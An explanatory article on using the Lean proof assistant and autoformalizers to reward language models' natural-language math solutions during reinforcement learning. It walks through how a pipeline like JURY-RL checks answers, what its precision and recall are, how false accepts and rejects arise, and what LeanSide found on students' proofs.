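# Using proof assistants to reward natural-language mathematical reasoning

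## What does Lean check when the reasoning was written in ordinary language?

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check the proofs. Researchers who train language models to do mathematics have started to use it as a source of rewards. The model in training writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose. A second model, the autoformalizer, translates that solution (or just its answer) into Lean, and the solution earns a reward if Lean accepts the translation. Lean checks only the translation, so how well the reward grades the prose depends on what the translation preserved.

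The difficulty appears even in school-level problems such as solving 2x + 3 = 17. A sound solution derives 2x = 14, then x = 7. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) changes the middle step to 2x = 16 but leaves the answer as x = 7. In this "lucky solution", the answer is still right, but the reasoning no longer supports it. A wrong solution makes the same error in the middle step and follows it through to x = 8.

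### Lean, the kernel and Mathlib

In Lean, the exercise and its sound solution look like this:

```lean
theorem solve (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : x = 7 := by
  have h₁ : 2 * x = 14 := by linarith
  linarith
```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the statement that for any real number x, if 2x + 3 = 17 (a hypothesis labeled h), then x = 7. The rest is the proof. `have` introduces an intermediate fact, here 2x = 14. `linarith` is a tactic, a small program that searches for a proof using the linear equations and inequalities already available. The last line derives x = 7 from 2x = 14.

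Tactics can be complicated, and anybody can write new ones. De Moura and Ullrich's *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language* describes a system whose users can change nearly every part, including tactics and decision procedures. Trust in Lean therefore rests on a small program called the kernel. Every tactic has to produce a proof term, a derivation in Lean's underlying logic with every detail filled in, and the kernel checks that term. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic can make a proof attempt fail but does not threaten soundness. The online explainer *What is the kernel?* adds that the kernel is small enough for outside developers to write their own version and recheck Lean's proofs with it.

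The real numbers and `linarith` both come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. According to Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026), the library had 770 contributors in August 2026 and contained 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated. A translator relies on Mathlib constantly, so if a written proof cites a theorem that the library lacks, a person or a program has to prove it in Lean first.

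There is a shorter proof of the same statement:

```lean
theorem solve' (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : x = 7 := by linarith
```

The fact 2x = 14 appears nowhere here. The tutorial *Basics of polyrith* makes the same comparison with a slightly harder exercise, deducing a = 9 from a − 5b = 4 and b + 2 = 3. One Lean proof follows the pencil-and-paper calculation in five lines, and another, for real or rational numbers, is the single word `linarith`. The kernel accepts both, which shows that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses but not whether the proof took the route that a person or model had written down beforehand.

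Lean can also accept a proof of a statement that isn't the intended one. Suppose a problem gives the equation 2x + 3 = 17, and a translator miscopies 17 as 19. The theorem "if 2x + 3 = 19 then x = 8" is true, so Lean will accept a proof of it and certify a wrong solution to the original problem. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of formal mathematics with language models, that a proof that passes the kernel establishes one particular formal statement, relative to the axioms and libraries in use. They treat autoformalization as a specification task because a translation can compile, and even be provable, while changing the mathematics of its source.

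*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, also distinguishes having a valid proof from knowing what the theorem means. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and produces a warning instead of an error, so a pipeline that only looks for errors will accept an unfinished proof. Listing the axioms behind a theorem exposes any `sorry`, along with any extra axiom the proof's author added. The chapter puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool that keeps the theorem statement in a separate trusted file and confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. It warns that the trusted statement can still be misleading. In a reward pipeline, a model usually writes that statement too.

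### Why use Lean as a reward at all?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program, rather than a person's rating, determines which of a model's outputs to reinforce. The program can run unit tests on code, and for mathematics it usually compares the model's final answer with a stored one. This works well for a problem like 2x + 3 = 17, provided someone has stored the correct answer, 7.

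If a model is asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, there is no short answer to check, so someone would have to read the proof. Training produces far too many solutions for that. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a training method that uses Lean, samples 8 solutions to each of 128 problems, or 1,024 solutions, for every update of the model. Chen, Fu and colleagues also point out that even when problems have short answers, collecting the correct ones by hand is expensive.

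An easier alternative is to have another language model judge the reasoning. Chen and colleagues list three problems with this: the verdict changes with the wording of the judge's prompt, the judge can approve a solution because of its formatting, and training passes the judge's biases on to the model. On their training set, 24.1% of the answers that the judge approved were wrong, compared with 15.5% of those that their Lean pipeline approved. The pipeline's error rate is still much higher than "mechanically checked" might suggest, and they attribute the remaining errors to the steps before the proof check, such as translation.

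How much a wrong verdict matters depends on the way rewards turn into training. Chen and colleagues use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which they take from Shao and colleagues (2024). The model in training, known as the policy, produces a group of G solutions to the same problem. Each solution, or rollout, gets a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

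Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, std is the standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes the text of solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the text of those with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping limits how much any one update gains from changing those probabilities, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model.

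If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction v of the group gets a 1, the average reward is v and the standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)). Ignoring ε, a rewarded solution has advantage √((1 − v)/v) and an unrewarded one has −√(v/(1 − v)). With 2 rewarded solutions out of 8, these advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. With 7 out of 8, they are +0.38 and −2.65. When all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Because GRPO scores each solution relative to its group, an error in one solution's reward also changes the advantages of the other seven.

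### Translating a statement and translating a proof

"Autoformalization" can mean translating statements or translating proofs. In statement autoformalization, a model translates only the hypotheses and the conclusion, which in the running example means everything before `:= by`. A separate prover model then looks for a proof by any route. In proof autoformalization, the model also translates the argument, so the Lean proof is supposed to go through 2x = 14 because the written solution did. Gui and colleagues note that most research has dealt with statements, and that translating proofs is substantially harder and drew attention only recently.

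Lean proves theorems, so a calculation such as "solve for x" must first be turned into a statement to prove. Gui and colleagues do this by adding the known answer to the problem in the form "Show that it is X". A reward pipeline can do the same with whatever answer the policy gave. The sound and the lucky solutions then both produce the statement "if 2x + 3 = 17 then x = 7", and the wrong solution produces "if 2x + 3 = 17 then x = 8".

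### Three things a pipeline can verify

To check a final answer, a pipeline only needs to translate the statement into Lean. In JURY-RL, the autoformalizer receives a question and an answer but not the written reasoning, so the lucky solution earns the same reward as the sound one. The wrong solution fails the check because the theorem with x = 8 is false and has no proof.

A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance, however. Chen and colleagues point out that their verifier returns 0 when the answer is wrong, but also when the translation or the proof search fails. Verification is therefore inconclusive whenever the pipeline ends without an accepted Lean proof. If the proposed answer to 2x + 3 = 17 is 8, a prover could show that it is wrong by proving that x is not 8, but on a hard problem it may find neither a proof nor a disproof.

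Another option is to turn each reasoning step into its own small theorem and check it. The lucky solution gives "if 2x + 3 = 17 then 2x = 16" and "if 2x = 16 then x = 7", which are both false. The wrong solution fails only at its first step, because x = 8 does follow from 2x = 16. A step-by-step checker can therefore locate the error and give credit for the valid inference after it.

What Lean checks depends on which hypotheses each small theorem contains. A natural setup keeps the original equation available at the last step. Then "if 2x + 3 = 17 and 2x = 16, then x = 7" is provable, because the prover can solve the original equation without using 2x = 16. The two hypotheses also contradict each other, so Lean can prove any conclusion from them, including x = 8.

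Finally, a pipeline can check the whole written proof with one Lean file that follows the prose from hypothesis to conclusion. A faithful translation of the lucky solution contains the line `have h₁ : 2 * x = 16 := by linarith`. Lean reports an error there because 2x = 16 does not follow from the equation, so `linarith` fails. The verdicts below assume that the translations are faithful and that each step's theorem contains only the line before it.

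| Written solution | Final answer | Each step | Whole written proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x = 14, so x = 7 | accepted | both accepted | accepted |
| 2x = 16, so x = 7 | accepted | both refused | refused |
| 2x = 16, so x = 8 | refused | 2x = 16 refused, x = 8 accepted | refused |

Checking the whole proof can also catch an incomplete argument in which every line is true. Suppose a solution substitutes 7 into the equation, finds that 14 + 3 = 17, and stops. Each calculation passes on its own, but this shows only that 7 is a solution. The theorem is that there are no other solutions, so a Lean proof containing only those calculations will not reach x = 7.

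Lean can detect such a gap only if the translator preserves it. If the translator adds `linarith` at the end, the tactic can use the original equation to close the gap, and the file compiles. The lucky solution also compiles if the translator writes 14 where the prose has 16, or skips the intermediate step and uses the one-word proof. Gui and colleagues want a translator to keep errors and gaps visible even when a single short tactic would repair them. Most Lean provers are trained with the opposite incentive, to produce proofs that compile.

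### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept rewards wrong reasoning or a wrong answer, and a false reject denies the reward to correct reasoning or a correct answer. The lucky solution is a false accept under any check of the final answer. That may not matter to a developer who cares only about answers, but it does to one who wants the model to write good proofs. Human graders of the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs, found correct answers with faulty proofs.

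GRPO makes both errors worse than a missing or misplaced point of reward. In a group of eight with three sound solutions and five flawed ones, correct rewards would give each sound solution an advantage of +1.29 and each flawed one −0.77. If the pipeline also accepts one flawed solution, its advantage rises to +1.00, and that of the sound solutions falls to the same value. If the pipeline instead fails to prove one of the sound solutions, that solution's advantage drops to −0.58, and the update pushes the policy away from it as hard as from the five flawed ones.

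## How is a natural-language solution turned into a Lean reward?

Researchers first used proof assistants in this way to choose between answers, without training a model. In *Don't Trust*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) had Google's language model Minerva write 64 solutions to each of a set of school-level problems. The usual way to pick one answer is majority voting, which takes the most common. Zhou and colleagues translated the solutions into Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and voted only among those that Isabelle could verify. If it verified none, they used the ordinary vote.

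For each solution, a language model tried ten times to translate the problem and its proposed answer into a formal statement. For each statement, it also wrote a formal sketch that followed the steps of the written solution, and automated tactics filled in the details. A solution counted as verified if any of the ten attempts succeeded. Averaged over five problem sets, a single Minerva solution was right 42.8% of the time, majority voting reached 61.5%, and voting among verified solutions reached 65.0%. Translating the statements with GPT-3.5 raised that to 68.2%, so a better translator added nearly as much accuracy as verification had over majority voting.

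Zhou and colleagues tried to filter out bad translations. They replaced the conclusion of each formal statement with "False" and tried to prove the result. If the proof succeeded, the hypotheses contradicted each other, so they discarded the statement. They also asked the language model whether the translation was faithful. Some mistakes are easy to miss. For example, if a translation treats 1 − 2 + 3 as arithmetic on natural numbers, Lean evaluates it to 3 instead of 2, because 1 − 2 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

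They also tried leaving out the sketch and letting Isabelle prove the statement by any method. The solve rate fell from 31.9% to 29.2% on number theory, from 61.8% to 60.7% on algebra, and from 61.0% to 60.3% on prealgebra. This simpler version checks only the final answer, and it was nearly as good at finding the right one. The Lean systems that followed also left the written reasoning out of the translation.

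*FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses Lean 4 to select answers. It trains a translator on 162,181 pairs of natural-language and Lean statements, passes the translations to existing provers, and uses successful proofs to help choose the answer. The gains were small. On 40 competition problems, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 32.5%, or one extra problem, compared with picking the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest. The headline figure of 8.33% is the relative gain. On 500 problems from MATH, a standard collection of high-school competition problems, the same model went from 62.6% to 63.8%. When no scoring model is available, *FANS* guards against mistranslation by ignoring Lean and using the plain vote if the winning verified answer has too few votes.

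A bad translation in these systems causes one wrong answer, whereas the same mistake in training changes the model that writes the solutions.

### From eight solutions to one verdict

JURY-RL (Chen et al., April 2026) uses Lean's verdict to train the policy. A word problem from *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) can serve as an example. It asks how many kids share 12 candies if each kid gets 4.

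1. The policy writes eight solutions, and a fixed program extracts the final answer from each. Suppose that five solutions end in 3, two in 8 and one in 48.
2. The most common answer, here 3, becomes the candidate. Chen and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the winner only needs more votes than any other answer.
3. The autoformalizer, Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, receives the problem and the candidate answer and writes up to eight Lean statements.
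4. A consistency checker, the general reasoning model QwQ-32B, compares the statements that compile with the original problem and selects one. Its instructions tell it to reject a translation that omits a condition, adds one without justification or corrects the problem.
5. The prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, makes up to 16 attempts at a proof and stops when Lean accepts one.

For the candies, a faithful statement and its proof could look like this, where `omega` is a tactic for arithmetic on whole numbers:

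```lean
theorem candy (k : ℕ) (h : 4 * k = 12) : k = 3 := by omega
```

The reward for solution i, whose final answer is $a_i$, is

$$r_i = \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat{a}] + (1 - \delta) \cdot r_i^{\text{fallback}}$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the candidate answer, δ is 1 if Lean accepted a proof and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If Lean accepts the candy theorem, the five solutions that ended in 3 get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. After GRPO's rescaling, the five have an advantage of +0.77 and the three have −1.29. If Lean accepts no proof, a fallback reward called ResZero lowers the score of the most common answer and spreads a signal over the other answers.

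Like the autoformalizer, the checker and the prover never receive the written reasoning. The checker's instructions specify "A math problem and its answer (no proof)", and the prover works from the Lean statement. One of the five solutions may have divided 12 by 4, while another may have added the digits of 12 and also gotten 3. Both receive the full reward, and the update makes the text of both more probable.

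Chen and colleagues give a harder example that also shows why they prefer Lean to a language model as judge. The problem asks for the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y < 72. The correct answer is 1152. Their language-model judge tried to solve the problem itself, reduced the two variables to one, assumed that x = y, and reached the wrong verdict. The Lean prover showed that x = 8 and y = 6 give 1152. It then proved that no larger value is possible by applying the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to 3x, 4y and 72 − 3x − 4y, which always add up to 72. A solution that found 1152 by trying a few whole numbers would receive the same reward as one that contained this proof.

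The translation in that example isn't quite literal. The Lean statement gives 1152 as the supremum of the possible values, the smallest number that none of them exceeds, rather than as their maximum. A set can have a supremum without having a maximum. For example, the numbers below 1 have supremum 1, but none of them equals 1. The difference does no harm here because the maximum exists. For a problem whose maximum doesn't exist, the same style of translation would let Lean certify an answer even though the problem has no correct one.

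### What the verification costs

Verifying one answer per problem keeps the added training time manageable. Without any verification, a training step on the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 100 seconds. Chen and colleagues estimate that the Lean pipeline adds about 200 seconds when every question and answer is new, compared with about 80 for a judge model. They store every verdict and reuse it when the same answer recurs, which happens more often as the policy converges on the same answers.

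The vote can pick a wrong answer even when another solution in the group is correct. In a training run on Qwen2.5-7B, this happened for 5.4% to 9.3% of problems, depending on the stage of training. Among the groups whose winning answer was wrong, 78–85% contained no correct solution. Checking the two or three most common answers instead of only the most common one made no visible difference to accuracy on 5,000 held-out MATH problems, which leveled off at around 72% either way.

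Checking every answer could also take much less computation. Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, note that existing answer-selection systems translate every candidate separately. They instead translate the problem once and swap in each answer. Lin and colleagues train a prover that handles all the candidates in one call. It matched the accuracy of separate proof attempts while using 16,400 output tokens per problem instead of 104,700. Both projects select answers without training the solver, but the savings would also apply to a training loop.

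### Does it train better models?

Chen and colleagues trained three open models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, going through the set six times. They used GRPO throughout and compared JURY-RL with several other sources of reward. One used the known correct answers. Another, majority voting, rewarded the most common answer without checking it. A third used a 72-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as judge. The table gives average percentage scores over nine benchmarks.

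| Model | Before training | Known answers | Majority voting | LLM judge | JURY-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 35.56 | 32.64 | 33.98 | 35.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 31.53 | 30.92 | 30.88 | 31.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 43.90 | 41.42 | 41.61 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL comes within about 0.3 points of training on known answers and beats the judge by 1.0 to 2.3 points. That is a good result for a method that uses no answer key, though its margins over methods that need less compute are modest. One such method did slightly better on the Llama model. Chen and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter model solve each training problem and used its answers as the key, which gave an average of 32.00.

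Only five of the nine benchmarks are mathematical. The others test code, instruction following and general knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B, JURY-RL ties exactly with known answers overall, but it averages 46.9 on the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.4 for known answers. It makes up the gap elsewhere, mostly on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. On the two smaller models, JURY-RL is slightly ahead in mathematics. In a separate comparison based on single samples, it is ahead in mathematics on all three models, by 1.5 to 2.3 points. These results suggest that the two kinds of reward are about equally good at raising scores on these benchmarks.

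The advantage is clearer when the model gets several tries and only one needs to succeed. On the mathematics benchmarks, JURY-RL then averaged 59.4%, 48.5% and 64.0% on the three models, compared with 55.4%, 45.5% and 62.5% for rewards based on known answers. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because ResZero encourages the policy to keep producing different answers. Some of these benchmarks are small, though. Each year's AIME, a US high-school competition, has 30 problems, so solving one more raises the score by 3.3 points.

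It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from Lean. When Chen and colleagues kept the Lean check but gave every solution zero reward in inconclusive cases, the average fell below the judge's on two of the three models. JURY-RL's lead over the judge therefore depends on the fallback reward as well as on Lean. The mathematics benchmarks also score final answers, so these numbers don't measure whether the written reasoning improved.

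### How often is the verdict right?

A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are right, and its recall is the share of right answers that it accepts. On Chen and colleagues' training set, the Lean pipeline had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for the judge model. The Lean pipeline therefore accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

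In another of their comparisons, on 500 MATH problems, the Lean pipeline and the judge had nearly the same accuracy, 87.6% and 87.2%. Each accuracy equals the share of right answers accepted, as would happen if every answer in the test were right. The test therefore measures recall, not how often either verifier accepts a wrong answer.

The false accepts come mostly from translation. The autoformalizer's statements compiled for 477 of the 500 problems, but the consistency checker's precision on these problems was 87.7%, so about one in eight of the translations it approved was unfaithful. On two outside benchmarks its precision was 80.1% and 82.1%. People also find it difficult to judge whether a translation is faithful. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, cites work that found substantial rates of semantic error among human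 experts.

Chen and colleagues describe autoformalization failures as conservative, because a failed translation leads to the fallback reward and never to a false accept. This is true when the translation doesn't compile. It isn't true of a translation that compiles but changes the problem. In the candy problem, Lin and colleagues describe a formalizer that drops the condition that each kid gets 4 candies and asks only for a number that divides 12. With the wrong answer 6, the theorem might then read:

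```lean
theorem candy_bad : ∃ m : ℕ, 12 = 6 * m := ⟨2, by norm_num⟩
```

This states that 12 is 6 times some whole number. Lean accepts it because 12 = 6 × 2, and would also accept it with 3 in place of 6. It would reject it with 5, so the pipeline would still seem to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Lin and colleagues tested translations by checking whether Lean accepted two different answers to a problem that has only one, since the translation must then be wrong. They translated competition problems with three open autoformalizers, including the one in JURY-RL, and tried eight candidate answers for each, one of which was right. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%, so nearly 12% of the statements with any accepted answer were demonstrably mistranslated. The true share is probably higher, because a bad translation can also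 allow exactly one answer, which can be wrong. JURY-RL's autoformalizer had the lowest rate of the three. The setup had no consistency checker, which would presumably have caught some of the bad statements.

More proof attempts increase recall but don't make the accepted answers more trustworthy. In the JURY-RL pipeline, recall rises from about 30% with one attempt per statement to nearly 90% with 16, while precision stays at around 85%. The number of wrongly accepted answers must therefore roughly triple along with the number of correctly accepted ones. Extra attempts prove mistranslated statements about as readily as faithful ones.

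### Precision depends on how often the policy is right

A precision of 84.5% isn't a fixed property of the pipeline. If the policy gives mostly wrong answers, there are more wrong answers to accept by mistake and fewer right ones to dilute them. Call the share of proposed answers that are right b, the recall R, and the share of wrong answers that the pipeline accepts f. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1 - b)f}$$

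Chen and colleagues report precision and recall but not f, which we can calculate by assuming a value for b. If half of the proposed answers are right, then 500 out of 1,000 problems have a right answer, and the pipeline accepts 88% of those, or 440. These make up 84.5% of everything it accepts, so it accepts about 521 answers in all. About 81 of the 500 wrong answers are therefore accepted, which makes f about 16%. The same calculation gives about 31% for the judge model.

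Now assume the problems are harder and only one proposed answer in ten is right, while R and f stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, the pipeline accepts 88 of the 100 right ones and about 145 of the 900 wrong ones. Precision falls to 88 out of 233, or about 38%, so most rewards go to wrong answers.

| Assumed share of proposed answers that are right | Precision, Lean pipeline | Precision, LLM judge |
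|---|---|---|
| Three in four | 94% | 90% |
| One in two | 84.5% | 75.9% |
| One in ten | 38% | 26% |

The assumption of one in two is close to what Chen and colleagues observed at the start of a training run on Qwen2.5-7B, where the winning answer was right for 50.9% of problems. That rose to 67.9% at the last checkpoint they report. One in ten is hypothetical but plausible for a weak policy on olympiad problems. Lean does better than the judge at every level in the table, though at one in ten neither is a very useful source of rewards.

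Keeping f fixed is also a simplification, and may be optimistic. During that same run, the share of winning answers that Lean approved rose from 53.0% to 70.7%. With f at 16% and recall at 88%, Lean should have approved only about 65% by the end. The reported 70.7% is consistent with precision and recall both staying at their original values, which would mean f had risen to about 34%. One possible reason is that the problems a better policy still gets wrong are the harder ones, which autoformalizers also translate badly. Lin and colleagues found that, among the statements Lean accepted, a larger proportion were mistranslated in harder problem sets.

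A false accept in JURY-RL also does more damage than one misplaced reward, because the verdict applies to every solution that gave the winning answer. Suppose that four of the eight solutions to the candy problem end in 6, three end in 3 and one ends in 8. If the faulty theorem above is accepted, the four wrong solutions ending in 6 get an advantage of +1 and the other four, including the three correct ones, get −1, so the policy learns to prefer the wrong answer.

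### Other training loops that contain an autoformalizer

Several other projects also use reinforcement learning with translation into Lean, but they train the translator. *Mathesis* (2025) applies GRPO to an autoformalizer, rewarding it for producing valid Lean and for preserving the meaning of the problem. *FormaRL* (2025) also combines feedback from the Lean compiler with the judgment of language models, so the translator needs far less labeled data to improve. Both need a language model to assess meaning because the compiler can't. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model for this task, deciding whether a Lean statement matches its source. One of the two outside benchmarks for JURY-RL's consistency checker comes from *CriticLean*.

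A better translator or a better assessor could reduce f in a pipeline like JURY-RL. In the calculation above, with one right answer in ten and recall unchanged, cutting f from 16% to 2% would raise precision from 38% to about 83%.

Another approach is to run the proof assistant before the policy trains and use its results as training data. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), a small language model translates grade-school word problems into Isabelle and writes step-by-step formal solutions. Isabelle then checks each step, assuming the others are correct, and these checks provide the labels for training a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. Nothing needs to be translated while the policy trains, but translation errors carry over into the labels.

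## Why does correct reasoning get rejected?

The JURY-RL pipeline rejects about one in eight correct answers. It translates only the problem and its answer, and a pipeline that also translates the written reasoning can fail in many more places. A sound solution can be rejected because the Lean statement doesn't compile, because Mathlib lacks something the solution uses, or because a step that any reader would accept takes many lines of Lean. The prover can also run out of attempts, or a consistency checker can reject a good translation.

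### Where sound mathematics gets lost

A translated statement has to compile before a prover can start on it. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, asked OpenAI's o1 to translate a textbook exercise stating that if a group G has 132 elements, then G is not simple. The model correctly used `IsSimpleGroup`, Mathlib's name for a simple group. When they changed "if |G| = 132 then" to "|G| = 132 implies", the model wrote `SimpleGroup`, which doesn't exist in Mathlib, so the statement didn't compile.

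Gaps in the library cause other failures. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a written proof that solves 2x² − 4x − 9 = 0 with the quadratic formula and takes the positive root, x = (2 + √22)/2. They say the formula is not well formalized in Mathlib. A translator that can't cite it has to derive the roots inside the proof, for example by completing the square.

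In the same problem, x = (a + √b)/2 for positive integers a and b, and the written proof reads off a = 2 and b = 22. Few readers would object, but a Lean proof must show that no other pair works. One way is to show that a is at most 6, since a + √b = 2 + √22, which is about 6.69, and then rule out every value except 2.

Even proving in Lean that the cube root of 64 is 4 takes some work. Wang and colleagues' proof rewrites 64 as 4³, converts the whole-number exponent 3 to a real number, multiplies it by 1/3 and simplifies. Lean treats numerals as natural numbers by default, and in the natural numbers 1/3 evaluates to 0. If a translator doesn't mark the exponent as real, the statement becomes 64⁰ = 4, which is false, so no prover can prove it and the correct solution is rejected.

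A prover can also fail to prove a true statement. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,560 Lean statements that experts of olympiad-medalist standard compared with the original problems. The best prover tested proved 16.46% of them with 32 attempts at each. The provers did worse when given a human-written solution to work from. Provers have improved since, but with any limit on attempts, some true statements will still be rejected.

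The construction of *FormalMATH* also shows how much a consistency check can discard. Lean's compiler accepted 92.4% of the translated statements, but only 32.7% were also approved by every language model that compared them with the originals. On one undergraduate-level collection, the models unanimously approved only 4.63%. Human experts reviewed only the translations that passed the automatic filters, so it is unknown how many of the discarded ones were faithful.

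Some correct reasoning is probably rejected because two correct translations can look very different. Feng and colleagues found that o4-mini translated "there is an infinite number" of solutions as a claim that the set of solutions is infinite, but translated "there exists an infinite number" as a claim that there is a one-to-one map from the natural numbers into the solutions. These claims are equivalent, but the automatic equivalence test couldn't prove it and counted them as different.

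### LeanSide: what happens to students' proofs

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured false rejects on proofs that people wrote. Their system lets students type or handwrite a proof in ordinary language and gives them feedback based on Lean. They deployed it for 13 weeks in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course and studied 23 students in individual sessions, where each student spent up to 90 minutes writing and revising proofs. Most were computer science majors, and none knew enough Lean to write such proofs in it.

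LeanSide processes a proof as follows, using language models throughout:

1. A preprocessor works out what ambiguous phrases refer to and splits the text into minimal steps.
2. A second module turns each claim into a Lean lemma, with `sorry` in place of its proof. It has instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student is wrong.
3. A prover tries to prove each lemma, using Lean's error messages to correct failed attempts. It can draw on a library of lemmas that the researchers prepared for the course questions.
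4. If every lemma passes, the system tries to derive the theorem from them.
5. Another model translates the lemmas and any errors back into ordinary language without access to the student's text, so the student can see what Lean actually checked.

Two researchers who knew the course material graded the proofs, and the course instructor settled disagreements. Of 137 proofs, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but did not reach the conclusion.

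| Experts' grade | Number | LeanSide's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct proofs | 56 | 11 marked as containing an error, 4 as incomplete |
| Correct steps | 1,038 | 18 translated unfaithfully; 40 of the other 1,020 rejected |
| Incorrect steps | 117 | 22 translated unfaithfully |

LeanSide therefore rejected 15 of the 56 correct proofs, or 27%, while it rarely passed a flawed or incomplete one.

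Only 4% of the correct steps were rejected, but a single rejected step causes the whole proof to be rejected. The proofs averaged about 8.5 steps. If each correct step had an independent 4% chance of rejection, about 29% of correct proofs of that length would be rejected. The observed figure was 20%, perhaps because rejections cluster in certain proofs. Under the same assumption, about 70% of correct 30-step proofs would be rejected, so the problem is likely to be worse for longer arguments.

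Guo and colleagues found two main reasons why correct steps were rejected. First, the lemma library covered the expected solutions, so the prover sometimes failed on an unusual approach or on a true fact that no expected solution needed. Second, students left out information that a human reader would fill in. If a student wrote P = UΣV without saying that U, Σ and V are matrices, the translator could treat them as real numbers. A mistranslated step could also make later steps fail. Feedback varied partly by chance, and one student who resubmitted an unchanged partial proof got a useful hint instead of the earlier confusing error.

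Most of the unfaithful translations had a different cause. In 12 cases, a student made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, that gave two matrices mismatched dimensions. The Lean statement couldn't compile with the slip in it, so the module meant to make it compile corrected it. This helps explain why the system mistranslated 19% of incorrect steps but only 2% of correct ones. In other cases, a student wrote something vague or trivial and the translator turned it into a stronger claim.

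These rates come from one course and a system built for speed, and the experts judged steps by the course's standards. Guo and colleagues chose faster models with weaker reasoning and expect stronger models to reduce the false rejects. A training pipeline can take more time per proof, but it will also have to handle a wider range of mathematics, for which nobody has prepared a library of lemmas.

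### Rewording alone can change the verdict

To test the effect of wording, Feng and colleagues wrote 60 rules that each make one small change to a problem without changing its formulas. One rule replaces "if P then Q" with "whenever P, Q", and another replaces "abelian group" with "commutative group". They applied the rules to 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 competition problems, then gave the original and reworded versions to seven models. When they sent some of the OpenAI models the same text 50 times, the output never changed, so differences between versions come from the wording.

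Their main result is that the two versions led to equivalent Lean statements only 19–56% of the time. This overstates the effect of wording, because a pair counts as inconsistent even when neither version compiles, and the four OpenAI models produced compiling statements only 11–24% of the time. The numbers also conflict, because by this definition consistency can't exceed the share of pairs in which both versions compile, which was at most 20.6% for those models.

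Rewording a statement could change whether its translation compiled, but it barely changed the average compile rate. Among the statements that compiled in their original wording, between 8% (GPT-5.4 on competition problems) and 45% (o4-mini on undergraduate theorems) stopped compiling after rewording, while about as many that had failed began to compile.

Translation into Lean can also change the theorem. One exercise asks for a proof that the integers modulo n are not a group under multiplication when n > 1. When the text began with "Prove that", o3 left out the operation and translated the exercise as the claim that the residues have no group structure, which is false because they form a group under addition. When the text began with "We show that", o3 translated it as the claim that some residue has no multiplicative inverse, which is true because 0 has none. Feng and colleagues count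 the first translation as correct, since it matches the benchmark's reference, and the second as a failure. A reward pipeline that used the first translation would reject every correct proof of the exercise.

Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, had language models write the paraphrases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Lean statements compiled on the first attempt for 37.5% of the original problems, 45.3% of those rephrased by GPT-4o-mini and 47.2% of those Claude had rephrased itself. When GPT-4o-mini translated the same sets, its rate fell from 9.7% to 7.3% and 7.0%. The models wrote the paraphrases from the formal statements, so the new wording may have been closer to Lean than the original, which could explain Claude's gains. Moore and Shah checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning by measuring the similarity of sentence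 embeddings, which could easily miss a reversed inequality. Gui and colleagues found that paraphrasing the proof as well as the statement also shifts success rates in both directions.

### What uneven rejection does in training

When some students using LeanSide believed that it had wrongly rejected a step, they sometimes added detail to help the prover. The students could spot these mistakes, agreeing with the experts on 99% of the inaccurate feedback. Training a policy involves no such judgment, and the update makes whatever earned a reward more likely.

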